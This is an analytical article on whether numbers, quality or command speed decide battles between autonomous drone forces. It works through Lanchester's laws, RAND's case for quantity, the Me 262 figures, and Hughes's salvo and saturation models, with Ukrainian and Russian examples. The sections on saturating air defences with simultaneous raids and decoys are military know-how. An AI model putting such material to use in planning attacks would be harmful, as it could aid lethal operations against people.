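# Numbers, Quality and Command Speed in Combat Between Autonomous Drone Forces

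## What mass, quality and command speed mean for drone forces

A drone is a vehicle with no crew on board. An autonomous drone does at least part of its work, such as navigating, finding targets or attacking, without a human steering it. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 brief by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The Pentagon has asked for about $54 billion for autonomous warfare in fiscal year 2027. If two forces made up mostly of autonomous drones fought, would the larger one win, or could better machines or faster command make up for smaller numbers?

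Suppose 300 excellent autonomous aircraft fight 950 mediocre ones. The outcome depends on how they fight. If every aircraft can fire on any opponent in reach, the larger side benefits both from having more shooters and from spreading the enemy's fire over more targets. If the aircraft pair off in separate duels, the larger side loses much of that benefit, and the better aircraft are in a far stronger position. Mathematical models of attrition, the wearing down of a force through losses, quantify this difference.

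### Three quantities that overlap

Mass means the number of usable units a side can bring into a fight, regardless of how good each one is. US doctrine instead treats mass as the concentration of combat effects at the right place and time, an idea that a Hoover Institution essay links to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Mike Benitez, who runs the company Purple Rhombus, defines "affordable mass" as "the ability to replace losses as fast as they are likely to occur", as quoted by the political scientist Michael Horowitz in War on the Rocks. *From Slogan to Standard* (Benitez, 2026) lists several rival terms for much the same purchases.

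A force can have much more mass in one of these senses than in another. Colonel Pavlenko, a Ukrainian officer, told the defence publisher Janes that Russia tries to launch hundreds of drones simultaneously, but that after flying 200 km they do not arrive together, which gives the defenders time to react. Counting launches would therefore overstate the mass that reached the defences at any one moment.

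Quality is how much one unit can achieve, which depends on its kill rate, range, speed and ability to survive. Software can raise it a great deal. The technology news site The Decoder reported in April 2026 that autonomous navigation raised the hit rate of small piloted drones in Ukraine from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, each hit would take fewer than two drones on average, down from five to ten. These drones strike ground targets, so the figures provide little evidence of how the same software would perform against other aircraft.

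Command speed is how quickly a force turns what it senses into coordinated action. At present, people are the bottleneck. Bondar and Mande count three to six people in a typical strike by one small drone: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. A force with 300 such specialists could keep only 50 to 100 drones in action at once, however many it had in storage. Software that let one operator direct several drones would therefore speed up command and raise usable mass. If it also guided the drones better, it would raise quality too.

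Cost also links mass, quality and command speed. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that a satellite-navigation receiver now costs 0.13 percent of what it did in 1980. He argues that cheaper components will lead armies to buy many more drones, citing Jevons's paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient coal engines increased demand for coal. An army that pays less for good guidance can have better drones, more drones, or some of both. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, is an example. According to Bondar's April 2026 CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, every mass-produced version has basic AI guidance, and Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the far more expensive Lancet.

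There is still some trade-off between numbers and quality. Drones that can coordinate with one another cost more than drones that cannot, which may limit how many Ukraine buys, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) noted. But numbers and quality can also go together, which makes it hard to tell why a side won a real battle. If the side with more drones wins, it may also have had better software, or enough trained people to use its drones.

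### Precise mass

Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, coined the term "precise mass" for the change in costs. *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, which he wrote with Kahn in March 2026, defines it as the use of large numbers of low-cost, increasingly autonomous systems with highly accurate guidance.

Militaries used to have to choose between precision and numbers. In the Second World War fewer than 20 percent of bombs landed within 1,000 feet of their targets, so air forces had to drop many of them. From the late 1970s the United States instead built smaller numbers of expensive, accurate weapons to offset the larger Soviet forces in Europe. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) argue in *Stealth and Scale* that few countries could follow, because precision strike required a combination of costly aircraft, satellites and highly trained people. Commercial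 manufacturing, cheap guidance and AI have since lowered that barrier, and Iran and the Houthi movement in Yemen can now field accurate weapons in large numbers.

This claim is about who can afford accuracy, and it does not imply that the larger force wins. Horowitz and Schwartz themselves recommend a mix of cheap and expensive systems, because submarines and stealthy aircraft can survive if the enemy cannot find them, however many accurate weapons it has. The idea's best-known examples set cheap drones against ships, cities or costly air-defence missiles. If both sides have cheap, accurate drones, however, neither gains an edge from cheapness alone, and the question of 300 against 950 applies again.

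### The kinds of drone

Horowitz and Kahn complain that the word "drone" now covers machines with very little in common. They prefer to place each type on a scale from "attritable", meaning cheap and easy to replace, to "exquisite", meaning expensive and painful to lose.

Reusable armed aircraft are among the more expensive drones. Some, such as Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, can fly for long periods and strike opponents who lack good air defences. Aircraft of this class can cost millions of dollars each. A newer type, the collaborative combat aircraft, flies alongside crewed fighters. The 300 and the 950 in the opening example are easiest to picture as machines like these, which can survive and shoot repeatedly.

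A one-way drone destroys itself when it attacks, so it resembles a cruise missile or an artillery shell more than an aircraft. The standard example is the Iranian Shahed-136, which costs between $20,000 and $50,000 and flies up to 2,000 km. Russia builds its own version, the Geran-2, and in 2026 the United States first used LUCAS, an American drone derived from the Shahed. These weapons mostly fly against fixed targets and the defences around them, so a contest between two stocks of them resembles mutual bombardment more than an air battle.

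Interceptor drones destroy other drones in flight. Ukraine has enough experience with them that in March 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy offered some for use in the Middle East. The last category is the small drones used on the front line. Some only observe, while others, called first-person-view (FPV) drones, carry a camera through which a pilot steers them into a target at short range.

A reusable aircraft that survives the first exchange can fight in the second, whereas a one-way drone can be used only once. A force of 950 drones could therefore fight for weeks if they are reusable, or be used up in a night if they are one-way.

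### How much autonomy is in combat use

Drones vary in how autonomous they are. At the lowest level, a pilot steers the drone all the way. At the next level, the pilot picks the target and software flies the final approach, so jamming the radio link no longer stops the attack. This level of autonomy is now common, as the Molniya shows.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a more autonomous system that was already delivering cargo at the front in November 2026. An operator marks an area on a map, software calculates routes for a whole group, and the drones fly there without satellite navigation. The operator takes manual control only in the last minutes. One of the first battalions to make regular use of the system doubled its deliveries within a month. Central software plans the routes, so this is group control rather than a swarm.

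A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. Journalists and officials often use the word for any large raid, and Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls it one of the most overused words of the war. LB.ua's *Від весільного дрона до рою* (2026) also distinguishes the number of drones from their ability to cooperate. According to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Serhii Kupriienko of Swarmer, a Ukrainian-US software company, uses a stricter definition in which every drone has full information about all the others and can decide independently, with no leader.

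Whether swarms are already used in combat depends on which of these definitions one adopts. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukraine was routinely using Swarmer's software in attacks. As The Decoder summarised it, a human marks the area, a reconnaissance drone maps a route, and two armed drones coordinate which will attack and when. This is coordination on a very small scale, usually with three drones and at most eight in an operation or 25 in tests, according to Ukrainska Pravda's account of the same report. Ukrainian officials who spoke to the news agency AFP in 2026, in Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, sounded more cautious. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, said that swarms were still in testing, and the deputy commander-in-chief, Andrii Lebedenko, thought mass deployment possible "in the coming years".

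Growing from three drones to hundreds may be harder than it sounds. At one stage, Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. If every drone must keep every other informed, a group of three has three pairs to maintain, a group of 25 has 300, and a group of 100 has 4,950. Engineers can have the drones share less, but each drone then knows somewhat less about what the rest are doing.

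At the top step, a machine chooses its own target and attacks it. US policy calls a weapon autonomous only at this step, when it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A single drone can reach this step, and a group can coordinate well while humans still pick every target, so autonomy and swarming do not have to advance together. Swarmer's US chief executive, Alex Fink, told AFP that the company wants humans to decide what counts as a valid target.

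Russia has probably gone further with a drone called the V2U. Bondar reports that examples recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other outside link. If so, no operator could have chosen their targets in flight. Observers have seen V2Us flying in groups of six or seven, and Bondar infers that they may recognise one another by markings on their wings. The report also describes an attack in May 2025, when seven V2Us left their planned mission, circled over a gathering of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. This is weaker evidence of autonomy, because V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July still had modems and a human may have been involved.

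*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Gerald Mako, Small Wars Journal, 2026) discusses a contested report that ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without a human making the decision. The claim comes from one drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Official policy prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception.

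Bondar and Mande still say that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy, even though they call the V2U fully autonomous in the same brief. Their standard seems higher than the Pentagon's, requiring the machine to work out the route, target and method of attack itself once a commander gives it a goal. The V2U very likely meets the Pentagon's standard. Neither side has shown a force of hundreds of drones that both choose their own targets and coordinate with each other.

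### What it means to decide

The question "Do numbers decide?" can mean at least four things, and each may have a different answer. The narrowest meaning is whether numbers decide who wins an engagement, a single fight at one place and time. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reported Zelenskyy's April 2026 announcement that Ukrainian drones and ground robots had taken a Russian position without infantry. The machines won that engagement, although humans still controlled them.

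A side can have a favourable loss-exchange ratio, its opponent's losses divided by its own, and still lose the battle. If the 300 good aircraft destroy 500 opponents and lose 200 of their own, their ratio is 2.5 to one, which would look superior in any table of results. But they have 100 aircraft left against 450, and they will probably lose if the fight continues.

A campaign combines many engagements in pursuit of a larger military objective. *Cult of the Drone* (Lushenko, 2024) uses the standard military terms, "tactical" for battlefield actions and "operational" for the effort to combine them. A side can lose most engagements and still make progress in the campaign. In March 2026, defenders shot down most of the drones Iran sent against Israel, US bases and the Gulf states, but the steady attacks destroyed some US radar systems and used up interceptors that the defenders could not quickly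 replace.

Winning the war means getting the other side to accept defeat. Lushenko judged, two years into the full-scale invasion, that drones had changed how the war in Ukraine was fought but not its outcome. That judgement predates nearly all the autonomy described above, but better software does not obviously overturn it. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues more broadly that Western countries put too much faith in machines replacing human mass, and that wars between machines may prove easier to start and harder to finish. A force that destroys every enemy drone still faces a government that can build more and a population that may keep resisting. The term "decisive advantage" should therefore be reserved for a lead large enough to defeat an opponent and keep it defeated.

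### The evidence available

No two fully autonomous forces have ever fought a war, so any forecast of one has to extrapolate from other evidence. Mathematical models and computer simulations can change the numbers while holding quality fixed, which is impossible in a real war, but their results depend on rules the modeller chose. Records of past battles contain real losses, but the fighters were humans, who tired, fled and surrendered. Live trials use real machines against opponents who are not trying to kill anyone. *Strength in swarms* (British Army, 2026) describes British, American and Australian troops still experimenting with swarms. Production and cost figures help estimate how long a force could keep replacing its losses, though not how well it would fight. Ukraine offers by far the most combat experience with drones, but humans there still choose most of the targets and soldiers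 still hold the ground.

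## Lanchester's laws: when numbers count double

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a mathematical theory of attrition in 1916. M. Osipov worked out very similar equations in Russia at about the same time. Lanchester meant his theory to describe air combat, although he also applied it to Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar. Under his square law, a force's fighting strength is the quality of one unit times the square of the number of units. Under his linear law, the number of units is not squared. If each of the 300 excellent aircraft in the opening example is nine times as lethal as each of the 950 mediocre ones, the excellent force narrowly loses under the square law and wins easily under the linear law.

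### The square law

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the square law in a few lines. Call the two forces Red and Green, with R and G units left at any moment. Every Red unit destroys r Green units per minute for as long as it survives, and every Green unit destroys g Red units per minute. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

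Here dR/dt is the rate at which Red's numbers change, and it is negative because they fall. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and gives dG/dR = rR/gG. Rearranging gives rR dR = gG dG, and integrating both sides gives:

rR² − gG² = constant

The left-hand side stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, Red wins a fight to the finish, because the expression would be negative if Red reached zero. The quantities rR² and gG² are the two fighting strengths, and the difference between them determines how many units the winner has left.

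To see why numbers count twice, suppose Red doubles its force. It has twice as many shooters, so Green loses units twice as fast. Green still destroys the same number of Red units per minute, but that number is half as large a share of Red's force, so Red also lasts longer. Each effect doubles Red's strength, so together they quadruple it. Doubling each Red unit's kill rate produces only the first effect, so it doubles Red's strength rather than quadrupling it.

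The kill rates r and g each depend on both the attacker's weapon and its target. For example, r is low if Green's aircraft are hard to hit. An aircraft that kills three times as fast as its opponent and is also three times as hard to kill therefore has a ninefold advantage in quality.

The derivation needs strong assumptions, which together describe what MacKay calls "a constant bloody mêlée". Every surviving unit can always find and attack an enemy, and it switches to a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last one. Units never waste fire on targets that others have already destroyed. Kill rates stay constant, neither side runs out of weapons or receives reinforcements, and both fight until one is gone.

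Suppose Green has the 300 excellent aircraft and Red the 950 mediocre ones, with g nine times r. Green's strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and Red's is 950² = 902,500. Red wins with √(902,500 − 810,000), or about 304, aircraft left, having lost 646 to destroy 300. With 900 aircraft Red would only have tied, because a ninefold advantage in quality exactly offsets a threefold disadvantage in numbers.

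### The linear law

Suppose instead that the aircraft pair off. Each fights one opponent at a time, and the surplus aircraft on the larger side wait their turn. If an excellent aircraft wins nine duels out of ten, Red loses nine aircraft for every one that Green loses, however many duels are going on at once. In symbols, dR/dG = g/r = 9, and integrating gives:

rR − gG = constant

Numbers now count only once, because Red's waiting aircraft neither shoot nor draw fire away from those fighting. Lanchester had ancient hand-to-hand combat in mind for this case. In the example, Green destroys all of Red's aircraft and loses 950/9, or about 106, of its own, which leaves it with about 194.

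The linear law also describes fights in which both sides fire blindly into an area, as artillery often does. Red's losses per minute depend on how many Green weapons are firing and on how densely Red's units fill the area. Doubling Red's numbers doubles its firepower but also doubles the chance that a random Green shot hits something. If Red occupies an area A and Green an area B, the equations are dR/dt = −gGR/A and dG/dt = −rRG/B. Dividing one by the other cancels both R and G, so the ratio of losses stays constant. A force can protect itself by spreading out, since doubling its area halves its rate of loss. MacKay suggests that a tank commander might place tanks inside the edge of a wood so that they can aim at the enemy while the enemy has to fire blind.

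The two laws diverge almost from the start of the example battle:

| Excellent aircraft left | Mediocre aircraft left, square law | Mediocre aircraft left, linear law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 950 | 950 |
| 250 | 809 | 500 |
| 200 | 673 | 50 |
| 194 | 658 | 0 |
| 100 | 427 | battle over |
| 0 | 304 | battle over |

Under the square law, Green destroys 277 opponents while it loses its first 100 aircraft, but only 123 while it loses its last 100, because by then its few remaining excellent aircraft face fire from several hundred mediocre ones.

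"Nine times as lethal" also means something different under each law. Under the linear law, it means that Red loses nine aircraft for each one Green loses, so 300 Green aircraft would be more than enough to defeat 950 Red ones. Under the square law, it is a ratio of kill rates, and the loss-exchange ratio also depends on the numbers on each side. That ratio starts at 9 × 300/950, or 2.8 to one, and averages 2.2 to one over the battle.

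Analysts sometimes merge number and quality before they apply the square law. MacKay gives the example of 1,000 troops and 20 tanks, with each tank counted as 30 troops, for a total of 1,600 units. This is wrong because squaring the total squares quality too. The same method would count the 300 aircraft as 2,700 and rate them eight times as strong as the 950, when they are about 10 percent weaker.

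MacKay shows that counting drones in groups of ten instead of singly does not change which side wins, because it changes both fighting strengths by the same factor. Coordination therefore raises a swarm's fighting strength only if its members achieve more together than they would separately, for instance by covering one another or by not attacking the same target twice.

### Concentration

Under the square law, a side gains by bringing its whole force into the fight at once. Suppose Green and Red each have 1,000 units of equal quality. If all of them fight at once, the two sides destroy each other. If Green's 1,000 instead fight 500 Red units and then the other 500, Green has √(1,000² − 500²) = 866 units left after the first fight and √(866² − 500²) = 707 after the second. Each half of Red's force has a quarter of the full force's strength, so the two halves fighting in sequence have a combined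 strength of half. In general, dividing a force into N equal parts that fight in sequence divides its strength by N. If Red arrived in ten groups of 100, Green would lose only about 51 units.

Dividing a force does no harm if the enemy divides too. MacKay points out that two identical half-sized battles fought at the same time must end exactly as the single large one would.

In the main example, the 950 mediocre aircraft must arrive together to win. In two waves of 475, they lose to the 300, which have about 200 left, slightly more than under the linear law. If just 52 of the 950 arrive after the main fight is over, the 300 narrowly win. Colonel Pavlenko's account of Russian drones that set off together but arrive separately suggests that this could easily happen. Reusable aircraft might keep formation better than those one-way drones, but 5 percent is a small margin for late arrivals in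 any force.

A smaller force can also change the result by adding a few cheap aircraft. MacKay finds that the strength of a mixed force is the square of its total number times the average quality of its units, which corrects a claim of Lanchester's. Suppose Green adds 31 cheap, mediocre aircraft to its 300 excellent ones. On their own, the 31 would have a negligible strength of 31² = 961. Added to the 300, they raise Green's total firepower from 2,700 to 2,731 and its number of aircraft from 300 to 331. Green's strength is the product of the two, about 904,000, just enough to beat Red's 902,500. The cheap aircraft help by drawing fire that would have hit the excellent ones, since they add almost no firepower. The benefit shrinks if Red can tell the two types apart and attack the excellent ones first.

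Some drones in a real force would scout, relay signals or jam the enemy's signals instead of shooting. In MacKay's simple model of support units, the quality of the fighting units rises in proportion to the number of support units behind each one, and fighting strength is greatest when half the force is in support. If instead a 10 percent increase in support raises quality by only about 5 percent, the best split is three-quarters fighting and one-quarter support. So a force that armed every drone would have the most nominal firepower but could still be weaker than a force of the same size that kept some drones in support.

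### Between the two laws

Real fights need not match either law exactly. The operations researcher Jerome Bracken proposed a general form with free exponents:

dR/dt = −g R^q G^p

dG/dt = −r R^p G^q

The exponent p measures how strongly a side's losses rise with the number of enemies shooting at it, and q how strongly they rise with its own numbers, since a larger force offers more targets. Dividing and integrating as before shows that rR^α − gG^α stays constant, where α = 1 + p − q. This makes α equal to 2 for aimed fire (p = 1, q = 0) and 1 for blind fire (p = q = 1). Numbers matter more than quality whenever α is above 1. MacKay notes that fits to real battles have produced an enormous variety of exponents, so the general form is of little use for predicting any particular battle.

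It is still useful for testing how fragile a result is. The 300 and the 950 tie when (950/300)^α = 9, which happens at α = 1.91. At any lower exponent, the 300 win. At 1.5, which analysts sometimes use as a compromise between the two laws, they win with about 156 aircraft left. The larger force therefore needs conditions very close to the pure square law to win.

MacKay also describes how a battle with aimed fire can depart from the square law when a few superior Green aircraft face a crowd of inferior Red ones. Green has targets all around and spends no time searching, while Red cannot bring all its aircraft to bear. Green's losses per minute are then only rG, as if just one Red aircraft could attack each Green aircraft at a time. With 300 against 950 and a ninefold advantage, Green would have lost half its aircraft by the time Red was down to about 229. If the rest of the battle followed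 the square law, Green would win with about 129 left. These figures show the direction of the effect more than its size, because MacKay had in mind numbers more lopsided than three to one and warns that the superior side may still lose in the later stages.

### RAND's case for quantity

In January 2026, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argued explicitly for quantity in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026). The report divides warfare into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It presents its analysis as preliminary and recommends that the US military use AI in ways that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

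The example of 300 aircraft against 950 comes from the first of these competitions, as ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes it. RAND takes its measure of quality from the end of the Second World War. Germany's Me 262 was the first operational jet fighter, and its main American opponent was the propeller-driven P-51D Mustang. RAND estimates that the jet was about nine times as lethal. By the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled that advantage, and the Americans had far more. The analysts suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest lead in quality any side can expect against a sophisticated opponent of similar standing.

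RAND estimates that a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American aircraft. An aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support. It does not need training flights either, so an air force could store it for years and test it occasionally, much like a missile. In the past, a side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total than an opponent that relied on quality. At RAND's price ratio, however, 950 robotic aircraft would cost about a third less than 300 crewed ones.

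ScienceBlog reports that the cheaper force wins this battle "every time". That is true of the equations, which contain no chance, but it would not be true of a real fight with a margin this thin. Even in the equations, the cheaper force no longer wins if the excellent aircraft are 10.1 times as lethal instead of nine. ScienceBlog also says that the excellent aircraft kill nine opponents for each one lost. That is what the number means under the linear law, and it would make the excellent aircraft the winners.

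The United States is already buying aircraft of roughly the kind RAND has in mind. Asia Times reports that the US Air Force awarded production contracts in June 2026 for two robotic fighters, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. Both are collaborative combat aircraft, designed to fly with crewed fighters, so the force will at first be a mix of crewed and robotic aircraft.

### Equal budgets

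A fairer comparison gives both sides the same amount of money. If one aircraft costs c times as much as another, one side can buy c cheap aircraft for each expensive one the other side buys. Under the linear law, the expensive aircraft must be c times as lethal to break even. Under the square law it must be c² times as lethal, because a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. At a price ratio of 4.7, the thresholds are 4.7 and about 22.

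| Price ratio | Lethality needed, linear law | Exponent of 1.5 | Square law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 |
| 4.7 | 4.7 | 10.2 | 22 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 100 |

A ninefold advantage falls between the two thresholds at RAND's price ratio, so which aircraft is the better purchase depends on which law applies. The price ratio is also uncertain. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* puts the price of an uncrewed combat aircraft at roughly a tenth of the original estimate for a crewed sixth-generation fighter. At ten to one, an aircraft nine times as lethal would be a bad buy even under the linear law. But the CSIS comparison leaves out development and upkeep, which are a large part of a fighter's cost. Including upkeep would widen the cost gap if stored robotic aircraft need little maintenance, but might narrow it if they need frequent software updates, test flights and replacement parts.

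RAND's case is stronger at equal budgets than in the example of 300 against 950. For the price of 300 crewed aircraft, the other side could buy 1,410 robotic ones. Under the square law, the robotic force would win with about 1,085 aircraft left, and the exponent could fall from 2 to about 1.4 before the result changed. It could also arrive in two waves and still win with about 430 left, although it would lose if it arrived in three. The 1,410 therefore have some room for bad coordination, which the 950 do not have.

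*Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, another RAND publication (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), suggests that large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems could help the United States deter or defeat a major power whose forces outnumber its own. That power could buy them too, and the outcome would then depend on budgets, factories and how quickly each side could replace its losses.

### What the Me 262 figures can support

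On 10 April 1945, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American bombers and their P-51 escorts shot down 30 of 50 Me 262s. The jets shot down ten bombers, the heaviest loss they inflicted on any single mission in the war, so they lost three aircraft for each one they destroyed. The estimate that the jets had a nine-to-one advantage therefore cannot be their loss-exchange ratio on a day like this, and must include an allowance for how badly the Allies outnumbered them.

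The square law provides one way to make that allowance. Because rR² − gG² does not change during a battle, the ratio g/r equals the fall in R² divided by the fall in G². About 900 American fighters took part that day. If we treat them as the force the jets fought, and the ten lost bombers as the only losses, R falls from 900 to 890 and G from 50 to 20. The ratio is then 17,900/2,100, or 8.5, close to RAND's nine. RAND may have used a different method, but anyone who starts from daily totals has to decide how many Allied aircraft the jets were actually fighting.

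That number is very uncertain. iModeler's *On This Day…10th April*, a hobbyists' history page, lists nine target areas for the 1,232 bombers and their escorts. In one of the fights, near Oranienburg, seven jets claimed four bombers in eight minutes. Most of the 900 fighters must have been too far away to take part. The same was true of the raid on Berlin on 18 March 1945. Phil Zimmer, writing for the Warfare History Network, counts more than 1,220 bombers in that raid, while the jet commander he follows, Günther Wegmann, attacked with a single squadron. The estimate of lethality on 10 April changes greatly with the number of Allied aircraft that one assumes the 50 jets faced:

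| Allied aircraft assumed to face the 50 jets | Implied lethality of a jet, square law |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 2.8 |
| 900 (all escorts) | 8.5 |
| 2,132 (escorts and bombers) | 20 |

If the jets divided among the target areas in the same proportions as the escorts, the estimate would stay at 8.5, for the same reason that identical simultaneous battles end like one large one. If the jets concentrated on a few bomber formations, they faced a smaller share of the escorts, so the estimate is too high. The bombers also had guns, and counting those guns raises the estimate.

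More seriously, the calculation assumes the square law. Under the linear law, the same losses imply that a jet was only a third as lethal as its opponents. If RAND's figure of nine comes from totals of this kind, it already assumes the square law, so the Me 262 cannot also serve as evidence that numbers overcome quality by that law. The day's losses are also weak evidence about how jets fared against Mustangs, because the jets were hunting bombers and the ten aircraft they destroyed were large, slow targets.

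The claim that nine is a ceiling has even weaker support, because one case of a ninefold lead cannot rule out a larger one. History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* discusses an earlier RAND analysis of air combat between the United States and China, in which American aircraft had a quality advantage of 27 to one and numbers still decided the outcome. The essay concludes that China would not need to match American quality, only to get close enough for its numbers to prevail. But 27 is above the threshold of 22. If 300 aircraft were 27 times as lethal as the 1,410 that cost the same, they would win even under the square law, with about 128 left. The 27 was an input to a model and may well have been too high. The essay's ranking of what matters in an air campaign still puts numbers first, then persistence, then technical quality.

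Leads in quality may well be modest between rich, competent opponents, because they copy each other's best ideas and put their engineers to work on whatever is beating them. RAND's ceiling is sensible to that extent. But quality can improve abruptly when it depends on software. Autonomous navigation multiplied Ukrainian hit rates against ground targets by between 3.5 and eight. Gains against other aircraft might be smaller, but an air force with a fleet of identical machines would be taking a risk by assuming that its opponent could never get more than nine times better.

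Using the 1945 number here also assumes that it holds for a quite different pair of aircraft. The history of the Me 262 doesn't show how lethal a J-20 would be against a robot like the Valkyrie. If the robot is almost as good as the J-20, the case for quantity is overwhelming. If stealth lets the J-20 shoot at robots that cannot find it, r is close to zero and even a very large force of robots may not be enough.

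### Whether drones would fight a square-law battle

Autonomy could bring combat closer to the assumptions of the square law. Software can assign each aircraft a different target within moments, so less fire is wasted. Machines do not panic or tire, and a commander may be more willing to let them fight to the end. Command speed also matters, but the equations have no term for it. They include numbers and kill rates, and assume that every unit is always in action against a useful target. A slow or confused force of 950 might have only 600 aircraft usefully engaged at any moment, and would then lose badly to the 300.

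Other features of air combat bring it closer to the linear law. Aircraft fight over large distances, and most of a force may be out of range of any given enemy. They also carry few weapons, so they cannot fire steadily for as long as they survive, although the equations assume they do.

Hiding may matter most, and on this point RAND's second competition is in tension with its first. According to ScienceBlog, RAND expects AI to make hiding easier. Its report describes "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, produce fake radio traffic and move real units while enemy satellites are out of view. Faster computers would not guarantee that the finder wins, because combining the readings of many sensors into one reliable picture can become computationally intractable as the problem grows. If this is right, many drones would have to search for opponents or shoot at places where opponents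 might be, whereas the square law requires them to see and attack a real target all the time.

Decoys would also protect a larger force while it gathers, but the larger force needs an open fight, where both sides can aim. With RAND's price ratio and a ninefold advantage in quality, 300 aircraft that could make their opponents shoot blind, while also shooting blind themselves, would beat 1,410 aircraft that cost the same in total. About 143 of the 300 would survive.

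## Salvo models: drones that are used up and defences that saturate

Lanchester's equations assume continuous fire, in which losses build up gradually and every surviving unit keeps shooting until it is destroyed. A one-way drone makes a single attack, which either fails or does a lot of damage. It often arrives in a salvo, a group of weapons launched together, and the defender can shoot some of them down on the way. Davis therefore classes drones with missiles as salvo weapons, which need different equations from rifles and artillery. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combats Equations* (1991) recounts that Jeffrey Cares, a US Navy lieutenant, had stated this distinction as a law, under which salvo exchanges are pulses of combat power that proceed in steps, not continuous attrition.

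The results depart further from Lanchester's as the pulses get stronger. In 1905 the American naval officer Bradley Fiske worked through a fight between forces with strengths of 1,000 and 500, in which each salvo destroys enemy strength equal to a tenth of the firing side's own. The larger force finishes with 841, close to the 866 that the square law gives. Repeating Fiske's calculation with stronger salvos changes the picture:

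| Enemy units that each unit disables per salvo | Larger force's survivors, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Continuous fire (square law) | 866 |
| 0.1 | 841 |
| 0.25 | 805 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 1 | 500 |
| 2 | 0 |

If each unit disables one opponent per salvo, the larger force loses 500 units to destroy 500, as under the linear law. If each unit disables two, the forces destroy each other completely.

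### Hughes's equations

Fiske's salvos cannot be intercepted, but missiles and drones can. Wayne Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, set out a model for the US Navy that includes interception. Suppose that G Green units fire one salvo at R Red units while Red fires back. The losses are:

Red units lost = (aG − dR) / s

Green units lost = (a′R − d′G) / s′

Offensive power, a, is the number of weapons each Green unit fires that will hit unless something stops them. Defensive power, d, is the number of incoming weapons each Red unit can stop. Staying power, s, is the number of hits that put one Red unit out of action. The marked letters are the same quantities with the sides reversed. Losses cannot fall below zero or exceed the number of units present.

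The model counts a unit as lost once it is out of action, which at sea takes only a quarter to a half of the ordnance needed to sink it. It assumes that weapons are spread evenly over the targets, that neither side outranges the other, and that the defence stops every incoming weapon up to its limit and none after that.

Hughes describes the equations as a tool for exploring, not predicting. He cites a thesis by Thomas Beall that reproduced 14 naval battles fairly well with simple models of this kind, but only after Beall entered the actual hit rates and targeting from each battle. Nobody has these data before a battle, and there are none for a war between autonomous forces.

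### Saturation

A defence that can stop 80 drones lets 20 through from a raid of 100 and 120 through from a raid of 200, so doubling the raid multiplies the number that get through by six. Adding drones to a raid only uses up more interceptors until the raid reaches 80, after which every extra drone gets through.

The 200 drones have to arrive together. If they come in two waves of 100 and the defence can reload in between, only 40 get through, and in waves of 80 or fewer none do. The ragged arrivals that Colonel Pavlenko described reduce the number that get through in the same way. Decoys help more armed drones get through. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest decoys. In the example, 120 armed drones alone would get 40 through. If 80 decoys flew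 with them and the defence could not tell them apart, about 72 armed drones would get through.

Instead of having a sharp limit, a defence might stop a fixed share of any attack. If it stopped 80 percent, 20 drones out of 100 would get through, and 40 out of 200. Evidence from Ukraine is mixed. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* reports that monthly Shahed launches rose from about 1,900 to 5,300 in the year to October 2025 and that the hit rate climbed to nearly 20 percent, which is consistent with saturation. But CSIS's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* finds that the speed and type of weapon explain interception much better than the volume of the attack. In May 2026, according to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Ukraine's interception rate improved even as attacks increased. Later that summer the rate fell in a month with fewer drones, partly because more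 of them had jet engines, as Euromaidan Press reported in *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop* (2026).

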